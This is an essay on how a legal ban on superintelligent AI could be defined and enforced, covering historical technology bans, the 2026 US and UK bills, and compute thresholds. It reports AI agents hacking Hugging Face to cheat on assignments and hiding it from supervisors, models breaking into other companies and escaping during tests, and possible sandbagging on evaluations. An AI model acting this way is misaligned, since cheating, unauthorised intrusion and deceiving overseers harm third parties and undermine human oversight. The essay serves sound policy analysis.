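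The trade penalty is the part that could transfer best to AI. A coalition that included the main chip suppliers could refuse to sell to any country that stayed out, and for now that country would struggle to find other suppliers. Finding a substitute for superintelligence is harder. In "Can a technology really be stopped?", from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that a ban could leave today's chatbots and self-driving cars alone and make exceptions for supervised medical AI. This would preserve much of what consumers want, but it would not satisfy a government or company that wants superintelligence for power over others.

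### Human cloning and gene-edited babies

After scientists cloned Dolly the sheep in the 1990s, most countries banned reproductive cloning of humans. Sandberg thinks the restriction has worked simply because hardly anyone wants the technology. He also finds little interest in blinding laser weapons, which governments banned in 1995 before any army had used them in battle. These cases show that governments can forbid something before it exists, but not what happens when demand is strong.

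Chinese guidelines forbade heritable genome editing, which changes an embryo's DNA in a way that can be passed to later generations, but they did not prevent the birth of gene-edited children. In November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. The public learned of the experiment only after the twins were born, and a third edited child was born later. In December 2019, a Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison, and China later made implanting edited embryos a specific crime.

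He Jiankui's small team broke the norm against heritable gene editing with ordinary laboratory equipment. The norm survived because scientists around the world condemned him, and the experiment put three children at risk rather than everyone. Punishing the first offender can preserve a ban on gene editing, but it would not help if the first superintelligent system escaped human control.

### Technologies that people gave up

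States and companies have also dropped technologies without an international ban. Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases of technologies that people delayed, held back or abandoned. *Paths Untaken* describes some of them, including radiological "death dust" weapons, nuclear-powered aircraft and the physicist Edward Teller's plans for a 10-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima.

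Maas argues that people underestimate how often restraint happens. Dangerous weapons that nobody built get little attention, and many decisions to hold back left no public record. When a record survives, later readers tend to assume that the technology would never have worked. They may therefore dismiss the technologies that states gave up and conclude that states race for every one worth having.

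This bias is probably real, but it does not show how large the missing record is. A list of restraint also has the opposite bias, because it leaves out technologies that people tried and failed to stop. The dismissive explanation is sometimes correct. For example, *Paths Untaken* attributes the decline of early electric cars to a cultural preference for petrol engines, but the batteries of the time were also poor. Maas accepts that motives are hard to separate and that many projects ended because of cost, doubts about feasibility or bureaucratic infighting. Concern about risks, treaties or public opinion seems to have been decisive in only a few cases, which are the ones that matter most to someone drafting a ban.

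AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects a narrower kind of case, in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm to others. One example is geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet, for instance by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. Korzekwa puts the possible benefit at $1–10 trillion a year and the cost at $1–10 billion, yet opposition from scientists and activists has prevented most experiments. Other examples are nuclear power, where regulation made new American plants uneconomic, and trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test vaccines.

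Korzekwa mainly doubts these cases because no single company or government could have collected most of the benefit, so the real temptation in each might have been closer to $10 billion than to $1 trillion. A frontier developer can charge for its model, so AI is probably more tempting than any of these technologies. Korzekwa also notes that the taboo on geoengineering research worked within a small scientific community. After a prominent scientist published on the subject in 2006, the number of papers rose more than twentyfold in two years. AI research is long past the point where a few scientists could keep it off the agenda.

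Most of Heninger's evidence comes from pauses of about 50 years, so it supports a treaty meant to last decades better than one meant to last forever.

### How AI compares in 2026

Sandberg concludes that bans can work when the technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, when few people want it, or when one authority makes and enforces the decision. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply in places that are hard to monitor, when the incentives are strong, and when many parties are involved. None of the bans he studied was completely effective. The American attempt to restrict exports of strong encryption in the 1990s is a warning for AI. It failed largely because code was so easy to move across borders, and the weights of a finished model are just as easy to move.

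Five features seem to matter most in the cases above. These ratings are rough judgements, and "yes" means that the feature favours a ban:

| Feature | Nuclear weapons | Biological weapons | CFCs | Cloning and embryo editing | Superintelligence in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce, visible input | Yes | No | Partly | No | Yes, for now |
| Few capable actors | Partly | No | Yes | No | Yes, for now |
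| Low private gain | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | No |
| Good substitutes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Detectable breaches | Mostly | No | Yes | Often too late | Partly |

The feature of AI that would most help enforce a ban is its main input, advanced chips, because few companies can make them. Nvidia designs many of the leading chips, TSMC of Taiwan manufactures a large share of them, and the Dutch company ASML makes key machines for the factories. Scher estimated in 2025 that about three factories in the world made all the central processing components for AI chips, though he called this speculative. China is trying to build an independent supply, so inspectors would probably have more sites to watch in the future.

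There are also few capable actors for now, and most are in the United States or China. But rival powers are harder to bring under one authority than companies in the same country.

Large AI projects are easier to detect because they use so much power. An Nvidia H100 chip uses about as much power as an average home, so a data centre with 50,000 of them uses as much as a town. Small clusters and research on algorithms are much harder to find, and methods for checking what chips are doing are still immature.

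AI does worst on private gain from breaking a ban, and this may matter more than the other features. Cloning has few of the features that make a ban easy to enforce, but the ban held because almost nobody wanted to break it. Nuclear weapons are the closest match for AI, since states wanted them badly and the scarcity of the materials did much to limit their spread. The match is imperfect because the computing power needed for a given level of AI capability keeps falling, while the amount of enriched uranium needed for a bomb does not fall much from year to year.

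### The money behind AI

The main objection to all these precedents is that none involved a general-purpose technology with so much money behind it. Scher, who supports a ban, acknowledges this. The market for CFCs was worth about $10 billion at the time of the Montreal Protocol, while Nvidia's shares were worth $4 trillion in August 2025, about 400 times as much. The comparison is loose, because it sets the size of a market against the value of a company, but Nvidia is also only one company in the industry. Scher adds that AI differs from nuclear weapons because private companies build it, and because improvements that make a model more useful also make it more dangerous.

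A commenter on Heninger's *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, on the forum LessWrong, argued that policymakers would also find AI harder to give up than nuclear power because it makes a profit sooner. A company can train and release a model within a year and might recover its costs a few years later. Heninger replied in 2023 that policymakers do not know they will get the promised benefits, since every new technology comes with similar hype. That answer is weaker now that governments can see what the models do.

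Scher's stronger reply is that a misaligned superintelligence, unlike a nuclear weapon, would kill its owner too, so nobody would survive to profit from it. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same argument about rival states. Investors have evidently not taken this risk into account.

Yudkowsky and Soares also reply that a ban could cover much less than the whole industry. If it left existing products on the market, most of the companies' current revenue would be safe. But investors are paying partly because they expect more capable models, and a ban would stop those at some point. A law that set the limit far above today's models would face less opposition from the industry but leave less room for error if a dangerous system needed less capability than the law's drafters expected.

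## Writing a legal definition of what is forbidden

A ban that still allows today's chatbots and medical tools must define the forbidden system in a way that excludes them. That definition determines what a prosecutor must prove and how early an inspector can act. Drafters must first choose whether to define the system by the harm it could do, by its abilities, or by something developers need to build it.

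### Outcome, capability or precursor

An outcome definition covers any AI that could cause a stated harm, such as human extinction or the fall of a government. It describes what people fear, and it applies however engineers build the system, so developers cannot avoid it by changing their training method. But it is hard to prove that a system meets the definition before the harm occurs. No AI system has ever overthrown a government, so a prosecutor who acts beforehand has only forecasts to show the court. A prosecutor who waits for better evidence may be too late to prevent the harm.

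A capability definition covers any AI that can do certain things, such as outperform humans at most cognitive tasks. Inspectors can test for this before release, but only after the developer has built the system. Testing this late is tolerable if the system stays contained, but much less so if it might break out during the test, as OpenAI's models did in July 2026.

A precursor definition covers an input or lesser ability that leads to the dangerous system, such as a very large training run or a model's ability to copy itself onto other computers. This lets regulators act early, but the definition may also cover harmless projects that need the same input and miss dangerous ones that find a way to do without it.

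Both bills introduced in September 2026 combine these definitions, though they use the word "precursor" in different senses.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced S. 5493 on September 23, 2026, and Representative Greg Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, a day later, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The bill would permanently forbid anyone to build or deploy artificial superintelligence. It counts a system as superintelligent if the system beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, according to Stan (2026) in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. The first definition is based on capability and the second on outcome.

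The bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年* adds evading shutdown commands, unauthorised cyberattacks and recursive self-improvement, and reports that the ban extends to owning or funding such systems.

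The pause on advanced AI uses a simpler test, which is whether a system's training took at least 10^25 operations. The head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust that figure every year. Until the department was fully staffed and had written its safety rules, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or deploy one that was not already public. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI, and would have to submit plans before development and get approval before public release.

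A drafter might want to change two details of the pause. If nobody may modify a covered system, a developer could not retrain a public model to fix a safety fault unless the rules made an exception. The pause also ends only when the department is fully staffed, which depends on the president's appointments and the budget Congress sets. It could therefore last for years for reasons unrelated to safety.

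Under the bill, people who recklessly breach certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Employees without decision-making power could be banned from the industry for ten years. Companies could face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as a legal action that dissolves a company, cancels its charter and permanently ends its business. HK01 adds that the company would forfeit its assets.

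Republicans controlled Congress when Sanders introduced the bill. HK01 reports that Democrats won both chambers on November 3, and that Representative Yassamin Ansari, an original sponsor in the House, urged them the next day to put the pause first on their agenda. Because bills lapse when a Congress ends, the sponsors will have to reintroduce this one in January. If Congress passes it, President Trump could veto it. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that Trump told the United Nations in September that the United States would "only encourage superintelligence".

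Anyone assessing the bill needs its full text, because the sponsors' publicity contains two different definitions. The definition in Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covers systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities across a broad range of domains", as well as systems that someone could easily modify to reach that level. The September 23 press release, which appears in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, uses "exceeds" instead of "match or exceed" and "most domains" instead of "a broad range of domains".

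These differences are large, because the summary's wording would ban a system no better than a human. That threshold is closer to the usual meaning of artificial general intelligence, and according to BillTrack50, a 2025 Senate bill on AI and national defence uses "match or exceed" to define general intelligence. Stan and The Standard describe the bill itself in terms close to the press release. MeriTalk found the looser wording in a summary when Sanders announced the plan on September 3, so the sponsors probably raised the threshold before they introduced the bill.

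### The Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill

Alex Sobel's British bill defines superintelligence as AI that can seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom through its capability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities". The definition makes no comparison with human intelligence. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* describes it as a definition by outcomes. It is also partly a definition by capability, because the word "can" allows a prosecutor to act on what a system is able to do before it does any damage.

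ControlAI, which drafted the bill, had earlier used different wording in an amendment to give Britain a "kill switch" for AI. According to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, that text covered systems that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". Because of the "and", a prosecutor would have had to prove all three. The bill drops international stability. It also drops the word "autonomously", so it could cover a system that acts on a person's orders.

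The bill would prohibit the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, reports that it would create new criminal offences punishable by large fines or imprisonment. The government would also gain powers to monitor, restrict or prohibit precursors. Mondaq explains that these are resources or inputs that could contribute to developing superintelligence, whereas in the American bill they are traits of a finished system, so the British powers could apply earlier. These powers are national, since ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* states its aim as preventing development "within the United Kingdom" and relies on an international coalition elsewhere.

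Sobel presents the bill as an early warning and wants ministers to treat superintelligence as a national security priority. The government will not back the bill, but it was exploring narrower measures against national security risks, Figueiredo reported in September. The Commons scheduled the second reading, the first debate on a bill's principles, for Friday, November 13, 2026. Mondaq expected the bill to get little further. Private members' bills rarely become law, and when the time for debate runs out on a Friday, a single MP can block one by objecting.

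### Applying the definitions to the models of late 2026

The American pause would clearly cover the leading public models. By the end of 2025, the largest training runs were probably more than ten times the bill's threshold, and an inspector could confirm this from a developer's records.

An evaluator would find it much harder to say whether any of these models "exceeds" humans in "most domains". In an invented example, the evaluator divides cognitive work into 20 domains, and a model beats the average adult in 14 and equals them in two. Against specialists, it wins in six and draws in three. The model is illegal if the law compares it with average adults but legal if the comparison is with specialists. Under the summary's looser wording, it is illegal by comparison with average adults (16 of 20), and arguably by comparison with specialists too (9 of 20). The evaluator could also change the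 count by treating programming as five domains instead of one.

Real models are uneven in this way, so a definition like this needs an official list of domains and a stated comparison group. Otherwise, expert witnesses would argue over both, and the defendant could probably afford to hire more experts.

The precursor clause may already apply. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that over a thousand OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face in July while looking for answers to their assignment. They tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their supervisors' instructions. This looks like evidence of deception and unauthorised cyberattacks. Besides the break-ins by Anthropic's models, MeriTalk reports that a Meta model hacked another company after a misconfigured test gave it internet access.

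The clause on recursive self-improvement is less certain. *AI is now building its own successor* (Barrett, 2026) reported that two disclosures from leading developers in September 2026 showed AI increasingly building its own next version. But Common Dreams describes recursive self-improvement as models building more advanced versions of themselves without human input. Under that test, a company could keep a few engineers to approve each step and say that humans were still involved. A drafter could prevent this by limiting how much of the work the models do.

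By contrast, the British definition probably does not cover the July break-in. The agents got around one company's controls and broke into another company, and neither is obviously a "relevant human authority". There is also no sign that they seriously damaged British security. An inspector could still build a case before any disaster by testing a model against a copy of a government network. If the model took control of the copy, that would be good evidence that it can subvert the authorities, but weaker evidence that officials could not stop a real attack.

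The table shows how the main clauses would apply:

| Clause | Evidence by late 2026 | Could an inspector prove it before serious harm? |
|---|---|---|
| US: at least 10^25 training operations | Leading models are above it | Yes, from records |
| US: unauthorised cyberattacks | Break-ins by models from several companies | Yes |
| US: deceiving humans | OpenAI's agents hid their cheating | Probably |
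| US: recursive self-improvement | Models do a growing share of the work | Depends on how much human work counts |
| US: exceeds humans in most domains | Uneven abilities | Only with a fixed list and comparison |
| US: could destroy or disempower humanity | No demonstration | Hardly |
| UK: could seriously damage national security by subverting authorities | Break-ins at companies | Partly, in simulations |

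An inspector could most easily prove violations of the clauses that already cover current models, while violations of the clauses closest to the real fear would be the hardest to prove in time. This is politically difficult for the American sponsors. Casar said that the bill would not pause all AI and spoke warmly of medical breakthroughs, but the precursor list, read literally, might permanently ban models that companies already sell. The one-page summary suggests a softer approach, with the department supervising the removal of dangerous capabilities. The final text would need to make clear when a developer may repair a model and when it must destroy it.

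### Can an outcome definition act in time?

The lawyer Katalina Hernández (2025) argues in *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome* that a ban on whatever could lead to human extinction fails as law. A rule that defines the offence by its outcome cannot apply until the outcome has happened, and nobody would be left to enforce it after extinction.

Hernández agrees with critics that courts handle fuzzy definitions all the time, but thinks society can tolerate the courts' mistakes. If a court wrongly convicts someone of murder instead of manslaughter, the result is tragic but civilisation survives. She also worries about how companies treat unclear rules. Multinationals arrange their taxes to stay just within the law, and get perhaps 80% of what the law was supposed to deny them. An AGI ban that companies could avoid to that extent would be useless.

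She expected a ban to follow the European Union's AI Act, which prohibits practices such as social scoring. The Act bars companies from selling or using such systems but not from building them internally, and it relies mainly on fines, which a rich company can treat as a business cost. The American bill, introduced a year later, avoids most of these weaknesses because it covers development and its penalties include prison and dissolution.

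Her remedy is strict liability for precursors. A company would break the law by having a system with a forbidden capability, regardless of its intent or how careful it was. She compares this with data protection law, which lets regulators fine a company for poor security even if nobody has stolen any data. She also cites European product liability, which covers defective goods however careful the manufacturer was, and American export controls, which punish unlicensed supply regardless of intent.

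These examples show that lawmakers can write laws that don't depend on intent, but they offer less support for her demand for crisp thresholds. Data protection law requires "appropriate" security, and product liability depends on what counts as defective, so courts and regulators have to interpret both. Product liability also compensates people only after they suffer damage. Export controls are the closest match, because officials publish lists of what needs a licence.

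Strict liability makes sense for penalties meant to remove a danger, such as suspending a charter or destroying a model. A 20-year sentence for an engineer who had no reason to suspect anything would be hard to defend, and the American bill allows imprisonment only for recklessness. But prosecutors would then have to show that a person knew of the risk and ignored it, which may discourage companies from looking for dangerous capabilities. Requiring companies to test for them would reduce that problem.

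Hernández draws on nuclear agreements for her bright lines, citing the ban on tests of any explosive yield, thresholds of 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of highly enriched uranium, and limits on missiles that can carry 500 kg for 300 km. Inspectors use the quantities as benchmarks for how much material could make a bomb, and the missile figures come from export guidelines, so neither is a treaty ban. But they show how a number lets officials act long before an explosion. For AI, she suggests autonomous replication, acquiring resources on a large scale, and systematic deception, though she calls these illustrations, not proposals.

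None of these is as easy to measure as plutonium. Suppose a law forbids any model that can copy itself in more than half of trials, and a model succeeds in 12 trials out of 30. The measured rate is 40%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 25% to 58%, so the inspector cannot tell whether the true rate is above half. With 120 successes in 300 trials, the interval narrows to between 35% and 46%, and the model passes. But more trials do not help if a better prompt or better tools would have raised the rate to 60%, or if the model recognises the test and performs below its ability.

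One commenter on the article objected that most of the proposals they had seen used computing power or chips, and mentioned the limit of eight advanced chips in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Hernández conceded that her claim was probably too broad, and said she had mainly meant the language of campaigners. Another commenter replied that campaigners only need a short demand and that lawyers can add the details later. Hernández partly agreed, but thinks campaigners need a concrete answer when a legislator asks exactly what they want to ban.

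In a longer reply, one respondent rejected a fixed list and argued that people will survive only if the leaders of the United States and China believe that superintelligence would kill them and their children. Those leaders could then publish a list of forbidden activities and add that any new route to superintelligence is forbidden too. Hernández answered that this is how a ban would fail, because politicians have little freedom to act when large technology companies object. She knew people who had worked on the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose AI and had watched successive drafts get weaker after comments from the companies that were to sign it. She argued that company lawyers will look for a way around the written text, whatever the leaders believe.

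Both points seem right, but for different kinds of law. Two governments that fear the same thing can enforce a vague promise between them with sanctions or force. Exact wording matters much more in court, where a company has good lawyers and rights of appeal. A treaty can therefore use a broader definition than the national law that carries it out.

### When a rule drifts from its purpose

A legal rule is misspecified when its test covers different cases from the ones its drafters wanted to reach. This can happen because the drafters chose a poor test, because the technology changed, or because people adapted to the test. Economists call the effect of adaptation Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people have a reason to meet it.

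*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, by the think tank Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), describes a current example. Article 55 of the Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, so the duty depends on how "serious incident" is defined. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a software distribution service, and has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI thinks uncertainty about what the duty covers may be part of the reason.

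The Act defines a serious incident mainly by its results, such as a death, serious harm to property or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. This definition may exclude a break-in by an AI agent that causes little damage, although regulators would learn a lot from hearing about it. So even in a modest reporting rule, a definition based on outcomes can leave out near misses. LawAI recommends giving more weight to the rule's purpose when interpreting the definition, and strengthening incentives to report voluntarily.

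Precise definitions can also stray from the harm they are meant to prevent. The commenters on Hernández's article discussed the American ban on semiautomatic assault weapons, which identified guns by make and model or by particular features. Hernández praised the ban for being clear enough to apply, whether or not one agreed with where it drew the lines. Another commenter replied that much of it concerned how military a gun looked, while more powerful hunting rifles stayed legal. The definition was usable, but what it covered was only loosely connected with gun deaths.

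The American AI bill includes two partial defences against drift. The annual adjustment of the 10^25 threshold lets officials respond when developers get more capability from less computing power, though it also lets a secretary friendly to developers raise the limit. The bill also penalises attempts to circumvent the ban. Many countries' tax laws have similar anti-avoidance rules, under which courts can disregard an artificial scheme even if it follows the letter of the law. These rules discourage the crudest tricks, but courts have to decide what counts as artificial.

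### A clear line or a vague one

A numerical limit makes it clear whether a company is complying and lets an inspector act quickly, but it also makes it easy to stay just below the limit. If the limit were 10^25 operations, a developer could stop a training run at 9.9 × 10^24 and look for other ways to improve the system. A vague standard is harder to design around because nobody knows exactly where it lies, but a court may take years to decide whether it covers a system, and the system can keep running or spread in the meantime.

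Vagueness is also a problem because American courts can strike down a criminal statute that does not give ordinary people fair notice of what it forbids. Defendants facing 20 years in prison would challenge a phrase like "most domains" on those grounds. A prosecution based on a precisely defined precursor would be less open to that challenge, even if the precursor is further from the danger.

The most promising compromise combines a clear limit with a vaguer standard. A developer whose project exceeds the limit, such as an amount of computing power, must ask for permission before work begins. Officials then apply the standard to the developer's plans, and the developer has to convince them that the system will stay within it. Doubt therefore counts against building, whereas in a criminal trial it counts in favour of the defendant. The American bill's charters and pre-development plans come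 close to this compromise, which also needs officials who understand the systems well enough to refuse permission, and a limit low enough to cover dangerous projects.

Such a scheme would stop some harmless projects. One of Hernández's commenters accepted this and proposed starting with a definition that is broader than necessary, then narrowing it as researchers learn what is dangerous. The commenter warned that waiting for a perfect definition leaves less time to enact one and gives the industry's lobby time to grow. But companies would press for every exemption, whether or not the research supported it, so a law that starts broad should specify what evidence would justify narrowing it and who has to be convinced.

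## Limiting training compute, and how the limit weakens

A law that makes developers ask permission above a limit has to set that limit on something measurable, and most detailed plans for a ban use training compute. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. A developer can calculate the number of training operations in advance, and an inspector can check the figure against how many chips the developer has and how long they run. The chips are also scarce and hard to hide.

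Training is also much easier to restrict than use. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, notes that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Barnett, who also worked on the draft treaty, concludes that a ban has to stop anyone from training dangerous models, because once such a model exists, the ban would have to control every small cluster of chips that could run it.

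### Counting the operations

A rule of thumb gives the compute in a training run:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from, often parts of words. For each token, the chips do about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how the parameter should change. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those parameters count in this calculation.

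The formula covers the main training run, but a developer also spends compute on trial runs, post-training and generating training data with other models. A law has to specify which of these count. The draft treaty covers any process that optimises a model's parameters, including post-training. It also stops developers from lowering their totals by using less precise arithmetic. But generating training data is inference, so the treaty's count seems to leave it out.

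The number of chips and days a training run needs depends on how fast the chips work. An H100 can do at most 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so 400 trillion (4 × 10^14) useful operations a second is a reasonable assumption. At that rate, a thousand H100s need 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days, to do 10^24 operations.

### Where the proposed limits lie

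The draft treaty would prohibit any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Existing models could receive at most 10^23 FLOP of further training. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP in mid-2025, and many of their developers had published the weights. Governments can't stop people from using the published models, but they can stop large modifications to them.

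A limit on cluster size supports the limit on training. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or equivalent chips, together outside a monitored site. A set that size cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would own one. At the speed assumed above, 16 chips need 18 days to reach 10^22 and about five years to reach 10^24. Scher and colleagues estimate one week and two years, mainly because they assume faster 8-bit arithmetic. On either estimate, someone with undeclared chips could pass the lower limit within weeks but would need years to reach the upper one.

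The table compares these limits with the pause in the American bill and with the largest current runs:

| Training compute (FLOP) | What it corresponds to | Time on 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | Monitoring begins under the draft treaty | 7 hours |
| 10^23 | Treaty limit on further training of existing models | 3 days |
| 10^24 | Treaty ban | 29 days |
| 6.3 × 10^24 | The 70-billion-parameter example | 6 months |
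| 10^25 | Pause in the American bill | 9.5 months |
| 5 × 10^26 | Largest runs of 2026, if the trend held | 40 years |

The last row extrapolates from the roughly 10^26 operations used in 2025, applying the fivefold yearly growth that Bengio and colleagues report for the largest runs. On that trend, the largest runs would now use 500 times the treaty's limit and 50 times the American one. A company with 100,000 H100s could complete a run of that size in under five months. The 70-billion-parameter model would be illegal under the treaty but allowed under the American pause. Some existing laws also use compute thresholds, but to trigger duties rather than to cap training.

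Scher and colleagues deliberately set their limit below the compute used to train the models of 2025, because nobody knows how much compute would produce a dangerous model and they wanted a margin for better algorithms. They note that arms treaties have also set limits below existing levels, as when the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 made the great powers scrap dozens of large warships. Under the AI treaty, by contrast, companies could keep running the models they have. Officials could also approve training runs above 10^24 FLOP for uses they consider safe.

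### How fast the line moves

If better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given capability by a factor of g each year, a capability that takes C operations today will need C/g^t after t years. Barnett cites estimates of g from 3 to 60.

If the training compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 each year, a capability that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP in four years (10^24/3^4). Sixteen H100s could then train a model with that capability in about three weeks. If the factor is 60, it would take 2.8 × 10^20 FLOP in two years (10^24/60^2), and a single H100 could train the model in eight days.

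| Yearly improvement | FLOP needed after two years | Time on 16 H100s | Years to fall from 10^24 to 10^22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 1.1 × 10^23 | 200 days | 4.2 |
| 10× | 10^22 | 18 days | 2.0 |
| 60× | 2.8 × 10^20 | 12 hours | 1.1 |

A fixed limit therefore becomes more permissive every year. The draft treaty lets officials lower its limits, but the cluster limit has to fall as well, and it starts at only 16 chips. To keep up with algorithmic progress, it would have to fall to one chip after about two and a half years if progress is 3× a year, 14 months at 10×, or eight months at 60×. Scher and colleagues expect that consumer computers would eventually be dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor those computers, and they think it would be wrong to try.

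### Why the estimates differ so much

The 3× figure comes from a 2024 study of language models released between 2012 and 2023, and it covers only initial training. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists similar figures: a halving of the compute needed every eight months (2.8× a year), a guess of about 4× by Dario Amodei, and an estimate of about 3× based on prices.

The figure of 60× comes from Aaron Scher's analysis of models from 2023 to 2025, *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*. For a series of scores on an index of ten benchmarks, Scher measured how fast the smallest training run that reached each score shrank. A weighted average of the trends gave 57× a year, and the median gave 16×. Scher expected about 20× for the following year, with an 80% chance of a figure between 2× and 200×.

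The individual trends ranged from 2× to about 30,000× a year, which led one commenter to call the method unreliable. The commenter also blamed two models that had used a lot of compute inefficiently, but withdrew this objection after Scher removed them and still got 44× and 16×. Other objections stand. Newer models may do well on benchmarks because developers trained them with those tests in mind, and some use more compute at inference to make up for less in training. Even so, the commenter's own forecast for the following year implied a fall of about 13×. Scher and the commenter disagreed about the method but had similar expectations, both well above 3×.

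Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews the literature and finds the evidence poor. Developers rarely disclose their training compute, benchmarks go out of date quickly, and few estimates capture post-training properly. Its best guess is about 10× a year, with an 80% range of 2× to 50×. Treaty drafters should probably plan for 10× and check that the treaty would still work at a much faster rate.

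Scher's figure measures how quickly others can reach a capability with little compute after someone has first reached it with much more. Part of that speed comes from distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a large one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities for 3% of the compute. Under a ban, developers could still distill today's large models, but nobody could build a stronger one to distill. Another commenter on Scher's post similarly argued that the outlook for governance is less dire if models trained with little compute depend on earlier models trained with far more. So 60× may be about right for capabilities that already exist and too high for those that nobody has reached.

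Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, give another reason to think a cap would slow the erosion. They took a small modern language model, removed its improvements one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed to perform as well. Most of the improvements each saved less than half the compute. Earlier work had put the total efficiency gain from 2012 to 2023 at 22,000×, but the researchers could account for less than 100× at small scales.

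Most of the rest seems to come from changes that help more as training runs grow. The biggest was the switch from an older design called the LSTM to the transformer, which today's language models use. Epoch AI reads the experiments as showing that this switch reduced the compute needed by a factor of 6 at 10^15 operations and 26 at 3 × 10^16. The switch and a better balance between model size and training data together explain 88% of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. If they are right, much of the progress that appears to come from new ideas actually comes from larger training runs, and a cap on compute would reduce it.

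This is encouraging for supporters of a cap, but I would not want a treaty to depend on it.

 

The experiments stopped at about 10^18 operations, so the results for modern models are extrapolations across five orders of magnitude. They also leave out improvements in data and most of post-training. Epoch AI notes that models had recently kept improving without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely explanation.

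### The research a ban would have to cover

Barnett thinks governments would also have to restrict some research to restrain AI for more than a few months, because better methods can make up for fewer chips. Scher and colleagues worry more about sudden advances than gradual ones, because officials can monitor a limit that weakens by a factor of 3 each year and adjust it. The transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of about 7, equal to nearly two years of progress at that rate, and the next such idea might come without warning.

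The draft treaty restricts four kinds of work:

- better training methods for general-purpose AI, if they would significantly raise its capabilities or cut the compute it needs
- ways of training a model across many scattered sites, or of evading the compute limits
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

Nobody could fund, teach or publish research that officials prohibit outright. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would stay legal. Any approved training run above 10^22 FLOP could use only techniques from an official list.

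The boundary would be hard to draw because a method that reduces the compute needed to train a medical model will often work for a general one too. If better data drives much of the progress, the ban would also have to cover the people who select and write training material, which is a large business. Surge AI, one company that sells such data, has reported revenue of over $1 billion.

The American Atomic Energy Act of 1946 is a legal precedent. It makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment someone produces it, even in a private laboratory. Courts have never settled whether that is constitutional. A similar rule for algorithms would affect a field that publishes most of its work, so a legal challenge seems certain.

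In *Why a research ban?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that no law can stop scientists from thinking, and that some might share results underground. They estimate that making it illegal to publish new AI algorithms would deter perhaps 99.9% of people and nearly all companies. The number is a guess, but the argument is reasonable because a secret network would have no academic funding and few chips. Gundlach's results suggest that many of the best ideas show their value only in large experiments.

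### What governments could not undo

Barnett lists 15 ways in which governments could lose the option of restraining AI and rates how hard each would be to reverse. These are the ones that bear most directly on a compute limit:

| Development | Effect on the limit | Reversing it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips that governments can't track | Large runs can happen in secret | Difficult |
| Training spread across small sites | Legal clusters add up to an illegal run | Difficult |
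| Failure of research restrictions | The other kinds of erosion continue | Difficult |
| Better algorithms | Dangerous models need less compute | Almost impossible |
| New methods, or more compute at inference | The training count misses part of the capability | Almost impossible |
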